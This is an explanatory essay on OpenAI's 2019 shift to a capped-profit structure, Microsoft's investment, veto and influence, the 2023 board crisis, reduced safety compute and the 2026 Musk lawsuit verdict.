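In a June 2019 email to Nadella and Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates, Scott admitted that he had been "highly dismissive" of the game-playing projects at OpenAI and Google's DeepMind. He began to take the labs' work more seriously when they used the same infrastructure to build language models that Microsoft could not easily copy. *A 2019 email from Microsoft's CTO to CEO Satya Nadella* (Confino, 2024) quotes Scott as "very, very worried" about the gap between Google and Microsoft in training models. One of Microsoft's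 models had taken about six months to train because the company's infrastructure was not good enough, and Scott thought Microsoft was "multiple years behind the competition" in the scale of its machine learning. Nadella forwarded the email to Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, to explain "why I want us to do this". He added that Microsoft would then make sure its own infrastructure teams delivered.

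Gates preferred that Microsoft "just do our own", according to Nadella's deposition. Nadella and Scott decided otherwise because they thought OpenAI's work on large language models was more promising than the alternatives. In 2026, Nadella acknowledged the drawback that had worried Gates, testifying that Microsoft could not build one supercomputer for itself and another for OpenAI, and that it was "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI", as GeekWire reported.

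These documents are an incomplete record of Microsoft's thinking. Musk's lawyers selected many of the exhibits to support his claims, which may explain why commercial motives and doubts about OpenAI are so prominent in them. This is less of a concern with Scott's June 2019 email, because it was first released, heavily redacted, in the Justice Department's antitrust case against Google.

If OpenAI succeeded, Microsoft also stood to earn more from Azure than from its capped stake, as Hood had written in July 2019. This took years to look plausible, since OpenAI paid for much of its early computing with Microsoft's own credits. In 2025, OpenAI committed to spending $250 billion on Azure, well above the $92 billion total of Microsoft's caps, but this was a promise of future revenue, not profit. According to Quartz (2026), testimony at the 2026 trial showed that Microsoft had collected roughly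 $9.5 billion in revenue through the relationship, less than the $13 billion it had invested.

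## Did the changes protect or weaken OpenAI's safety mission?

The 2019 changes gave OpenAI the money to stay at the front of AI research, but they weakened several of the safeguards it had promised. Within 15 months OpenAI was selling access to its models. Microsoft could block the sort of merger OpenAI had offered to make to avoid a race. The nonprofit's board dismissed Altman in 2023 but could not make the decision last. It is harder to say whether OpenAI would have done more for safety as a charity, because a charity might not have had the money to build leading systems.

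People disagreed about the restructuring from the start. Alex Irpan, a machine learning researcher, described both sides in *So Hey, That Open AI LP Thing*, which he wrote the day after the announcement but did not share widely until later. He wrote that supporters mostly saw a serious chance of AGI in the near term, something like 5 percent or more, and accepted a for-profit as a necessary evil. Many critics did not believe that OpenAI meant what it said about AGI, and suspected that it just wanted to stay solvent. *How OpenAI, Founded to Keep Powerful A.I. Out of Corporate Hands* (Kahn, 2019) quoted one doubter, Ben Recht of the University of California, Berkeley, who called OpenAI a "weird Silicon Valley vanity project".

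Irpan was a lukewarm supporter of the restructuring. He wrote that if AGI came soon, it would be good that OpenAI had raised the money, and that if it did not, investors would lose their stakes and the world would get some interesting research. He did not foresee that OpenAI might become enormously valuable by selling systems that fell short of AGI, and much of the later trouble came from that success.

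### Did safety need a lab at the frontier?

Brockman and Sutskever, who signed the March 2019 announcement, argued that the most impressive AI systems use the most computing power and that OpenAI therefore had to grow much faster than planned. Sutskever wrote on Reddit that day, in a comment that TechCrunch quoted, that "there is no way of staying at the cutting edge of AI research" without a massive increase in spending on compute. Their argument relies on the Charter's claim that a lab can influence how AGI turns out only if it is among the leaders.

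One objection is that a lab that raises billions to stay ahead pushes its rivals to do the same. OpenAI had warned in its Charter about a race that left no time for precautions. People who work on AI safety call this "acceleration risk", as the journalist Karen Hao explains in "Gods and Demons", a chapter of her 2025 book *Empire of AI*.

There is good evidence that OpenAI joined such a race. Microsoft invested partly because its chief technology officer feared falling behind Google. At the 2026 trial, OpenAI's lawyers defended the restructuring as necessary to compete with Google DeepMind, The Decoder (2026) reported. In an October 2022 email to the board, which Willison quotes, Altman proposed releasing a model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers. He wanted to release it before Stability, a rival company, or anyone else released one, and thought this would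 make it "harder for new efforts to get funded". Releasing a model sooner in order to hold others back is hard to reconcile with the Charter's promise of cooperation, though the email is compatible with a concern for safety, since fewer competitors might have made the race less intense.

Some evidence also supports the frontier argument. Hao writes that several techniques behind OpenAI's success began as safety projects, including reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. Funding for AI safety research by effective altruists, a movement that tries to do good by calculation, rose above $100 million a year in 2021 and 2022, after averaging less than half that over the previous seven years. Most of the increase came from a few rich donors, but Hao also credits a growing belief that the leap from GPT-2 to GPT-3 had made the problem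 urgent. OpenAI's progress seems to have drawn money into safety research while giving people more reason to worry. Many of the safety researchers felt that OpenAI had turned their work against its purpose.

OpenAI also gave safety research much less computing power than it had promised. In mid-2023 it pledged a fifth of its computing power to a "superalignment" team, whose job was to prevent advanced AI from disempowering humanity or driving it extinct. According to Tech Brew, which summarized a 2026 New Yorker investigation of Altman, the team received only about 1 to 2 percent, on the oldest hardware, before OpenAI dissolved it. Irpan had trusted OpenAI in 2019 partly because it already had a team working on AGI safety, but by 2026 OpenAI had closed most of its safety teams. Still, even 1 or 2 percent may well have been more computing power than a charity could have bought.

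Google would probably have kept building larger systems whatever OpenAI did, since it had its own AI labs and, in 2017, far more processors than OpenAI. By becoming a for-profit, OpenAI added another well-funded competitor to a race it had not started, and there is little evidence that it used its position to slow the others down.

### Could the nonprofit's board enforce the mission?

OpenAI's main answer to worries about investors was that the nonprofit's board controlled the company. On November 17, 2023, the board used that control to dismiss Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Fortune (2025) attributes the decision to concerns about his leadership and communication with the board, particularly on AI safety. Most of the staff turned against the board, and four days after the dismissal OpenAI announced that Altman would return.

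The board had the legal power to remove Altman as chief executive. It did so without asking any investor, and no court overruled it. But it could not keep the company running without him. Over the weekend, Microsoft prepared a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI, that could take in Altman and his colleagues. According to court filings reported by GeekWire, Microsoft estimated that absorbing OpenAI's team would cost about $25 billion, enough to match their pay and unvested equity. The directors could therefore either reinstate Altman or risk controlling a company with hardly any employees.

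Microsoft's executives also helped choose the next directors, although the company had no seat on the board and no formal say in who sat on it. Altman texted Nadella to ask whether one candidate was acceptable, and Nadella answered "No". Scott's answer on one candidate was a "strong strong no". Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, considered the economist Larry Summers "too risky", but Summers joined the board anyway. Brockman had told Kahn in July 2019 that Microsoft was entitled to a seat on the nonprofit's board but had not taken it up. In 2023 Microsoft got much of the influence that a seat would have given it.

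In 2019 Irpan had listed a related question from critics about whether directors with stakes in OpenAI LP might use their wealth to take over the board. OpenAI's conflict-of-interest rules dealt with that danger but did not cover pressure from employees and investors outside the board. OpenAI had introduced equity to attract and keep staff, and by 2023 that equity also gave them a financial reason to want Altman back. Loyalty to him clearly mattered as well.

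The directors were partly responsible for the failure. They gave Mira Murati, whom they had chosen as interim chief executive, less than a day to prepare, and they gave the public a terse explanation. They had also been poorly informed for some time. Two of them, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, learned of ChatGPT's launch from screenshots on social media. Toner testified that she was "used to the board not being very informed". A better-prepared board might have done better, but the workforce and an investor could still have left together.

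### Did one restructuring lead to another?

Critics in 2019 also questioned what would stop OpenAI from becoming more like an ordinary company. Irpan asked how anyone could know that the 100x cap would not become 1,000x, though he described this as other people's worry more than his own. OpenAI gave no guarantee, saying in its March announcement that it might change the structure as the world changed but was committed to its mission "legally and personally".

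The prediction about the cap was wrong at first, since OpenAI gave later investors lower multiples, as promised. But OpenAI later loosened the limits even more than predicted. In 2023 it agreed to a cap that grew every year, and in 2025 it dropped the caps altogether.

The nonprofit's control came under pressure earlier than outsiders knew. In February 2022, nine months before ChatGPT came out, Altman shared plans with Microsoft to change "our unusual structure". One aim was to remove the nonprofit from "formal control" to reduce "private benefit risk", according to the *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*. In tax law, private benefit means the use of a charity's assets to serve private interests. A charity that controlled a growing business did face that risk, but OpenAI could also have reduced it by limiting the business. In the end, the nonprofit kept the right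 to appoint the directors.

The first restructuring may not have caused the later ones. OpenAI's costs kept rising, and a charity that needed tens of billions of dollars might have had to convert anyway. But the first change made the next one easier, because once OpenAI had investors, it needed them for each new round. Donors can also attach conditions to their gifts, but investors had a return to protect, and by 2025 they could make their money conditional on better terms.

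### Products and secrecy

In March 2019 OpenAI said it could build the most value by focusing on new technology, "not commercial products", and that it hoped to work out how to produce a return only after creating safe AGI. Critics expected investors to change this. TechCrunch wrote that OpenAI's decisions would now be "very much informed" by the need for a financial return, and asked how it would differ from the big companies it had contrasted itself with.

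The plan changed that July, when OpenAI agreed to license technology to Microsoft. In June 2020 it launched its first commercial product, an application programming interface (API) that let customers send text to GPT-3 and receive its response without having a copy of the model. That September Microsoft took an exclusive license to GPT-3. Other customers could still use the API, but only Microsoft had access to the underlying model. Musk wrote on Twitter that this seemed "like the opposite of open" and that Microsoft had "essentially captured" OpenAI. Notes from a Microsoft meeting the next month record a concern about getting "caught up in something" because of what "we are effectively owning," which Judge Gonzalez Rogers took to mean OpenAI.

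Brockman had already answered this objection, telling Kahn that OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation" to license any given technology and would refuse if a license went against the mission. But the contract Microsoft signed that month gave it an exclusive license to one model, possibly GPT-3, for one year. Brockman's description fits that contract only if OpenAI could choose which model to license.

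Safety is also an argument for keeping a model private. A company that runs a model on its own computers can cut off a customer who misuses it, but it cannot recall a model it has published. OpenAI had already said in the Charter that safety concerns would lead it to publish less, and in early 2019 it had held back its language model GPT-2. This argument could justify the API, but it does little to explain the exclusive rights OpenAI gave one company, which look like an ordinary commercial trade.

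Microsoft's influence became easier to see over the next two years. While negotiating the 2021 investment, Altman wrote to Microsoft that he wanted "to make you all a bunch of money as quickly as we can". In 2022, according to Murati's notes from the time, the goal people at OpenAI mentioned most often was $100 million in revenue. She testified that Altman called this important to keep Microsoft investing. OpenAI expanded its sales team in response. In January 2023, Nadella asked when OpenAI would start charging for ChatGPT and said sooner was best.

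OpenAI's statement about commercial products began with "Today", so it described current plans rather than making a promise. High computing bills might have pushed even a charity to sell something. But the revenue target shows that an investor's expectations directly shaped OpenAI's priorities, much as the critics had predicted.

### Could Microsoft have blocked the stop-and-assist clause?

In July 2019, Microsoft obtained a veto over OpenAI's mergers, including the kind OpenAI had offered to make to avoid a race. Microsoft could have lost its expected profits and an important cloud customer through such a merger, perhaps to Google's benefit, so it would have had strong reasons to object.

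The conflict alarmed Dario Amodei, who led safety work at OpenAI and had argued for putting a "merge and assist" clause in the Charter. Tech Brew reports that the clause was his top safety demand during the Microsoft negotiations and that he discovered the veto as the deal was closing. The account comes from more than 200 pages of notes Amodei took while at OpenAI. He is not a neutral witness, since he co-founded and now runs the rival lab Anthropic and had come to believe that "the problem with OpenAI is Sam himself". But an OpenAI memo from June 2019 confirms that Microsoft was getting approval rights over mergers.

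Hao's account is more general. She writes that Amodei objected to Altman's "lack of transparency on the Microsoft deal" and saw it as part of Altman's habit of telling people what they wanted to hear. Amodei considered this behavior immoral and thought it could endanger humanity. He and Anthropic's other founders also disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about how seriously to take the risk of an AI catastrophe. Hao does not single out the veto in that chapter, so saying that they left because of it would go too far. Their departure added another competitor to the race that the stop-and-assist clause was meant to prevent.

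Whether OpenAI could have helped a rival without merging is less clear. The Charter's promise to stop competing and start assisting does not necessarily require a merger. OpenAI could probably have stopped a training run, shared safety research or lent some of its researchers without Microsoft's consent, since none of these is among the Major Decisions that GeekWire lists, though the list may be incomplete. Other parts of the deal could still have limited this help. For example, OpenAI could not have given a rival commercial rights to a model while Microsoft held an exclusive license to it. And if OpenAI had transferred most of its staff and technology, Microsoft could have argued that this amounted to a merger or dissolution.

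OpenAI could have argued that Microsoft had no right to block even a full merger if the Charter called for it, because investors had signed an agreement to put the Charter first. Microsoft could have replied that the agreement limited what it could expect to earn, not how it could vote. No court has ruled on this. The veto did not cancel the clause, but in an emergency OpenAI might have had to negotiate with Microsoft, or sue it, before it could fulfill its promise completely by merging.

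### What did the Musk lawsuit decide?

Musk's lawsuit could have tested whether OpenAI broke its founding commitments, but it ended on a question of timing. On January 15, 2026, Judge Gonzalez Rogers sent four claims against OpenAI to a jury: breach of charitable trust (misusing money given for a charitable purpose), fraud, constructive fraud (a breach of a duty of trust that misleads someone) and unjust enrichment. She also let the jury hear a claim that Microsoft had knowingly helped OpenAI breach its duties, but dismissed two other claims against Microsoft.

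OpenAI had argued that Musk could not sue over gifts he made through intermediaries, such as funds that hold donors' money and pass it on to charities. Gonzalez Rogers disagreed and left the jury to decide whether he had given the money on condition that OpenAI remain open source and a nonprofit.

The jury also had to decide when Musk discovered the alleged wrong, or should have. The limit for fraud was three years and he sued in August 2024, so the fraud claim was too late if he had enough information before August 2021. OpenAI pointed to Musk's testimony that he had begun to suspect in 2017 that he was being "swindled." Altman sent him a term sheet for OpenAI LP in 2018 and a draft of the announcement in March 2019, and Microsoft made its investment public that July. Musk answered that OpenAI had changed gradually and had told him too little about the cap and the transfer of assets. He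 said he understood the full extent only in 2023, when Microsoft invested $10 billion.

On May 18, 2026, the jury found that Musk had sued too late. The jurors answered only the questions about the time limit and did not rule on the allegations, according to The Decoder. Gonzalez Rogers upheld the verdict, saying a substantial amount of evidence supported it.

The verdict was about whether Musk sued in time, so it does not establish that the restructuring was lawful or that OpenAI kept its promises. In the January order, Gonzalez Rogers decided only that there was enough evidence for a trial, not that OpenAI had broken the law or its promises. The jury's finding does count against Musk's argument that he could not have known sooner. But the size of the total cap and Microsoft's approval rights became public only through the lawsuit, so the finding does not mean that OpenAI had disclosed everything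 by 2021.

Musk had asked for Altman's removal from the board, an end to OpenAI's for-profit status, and damages in the hundreds of billions of dollars, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. After the verdict, he said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The appeal would probably challenge both the jury's view of the timing and the dismissal of the case, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Refuses to Accept OpenAI Lawsuit Defeat*. Even if he won on those points, another trial would probably be needed to settle whether OpenAI had done anything wrong.
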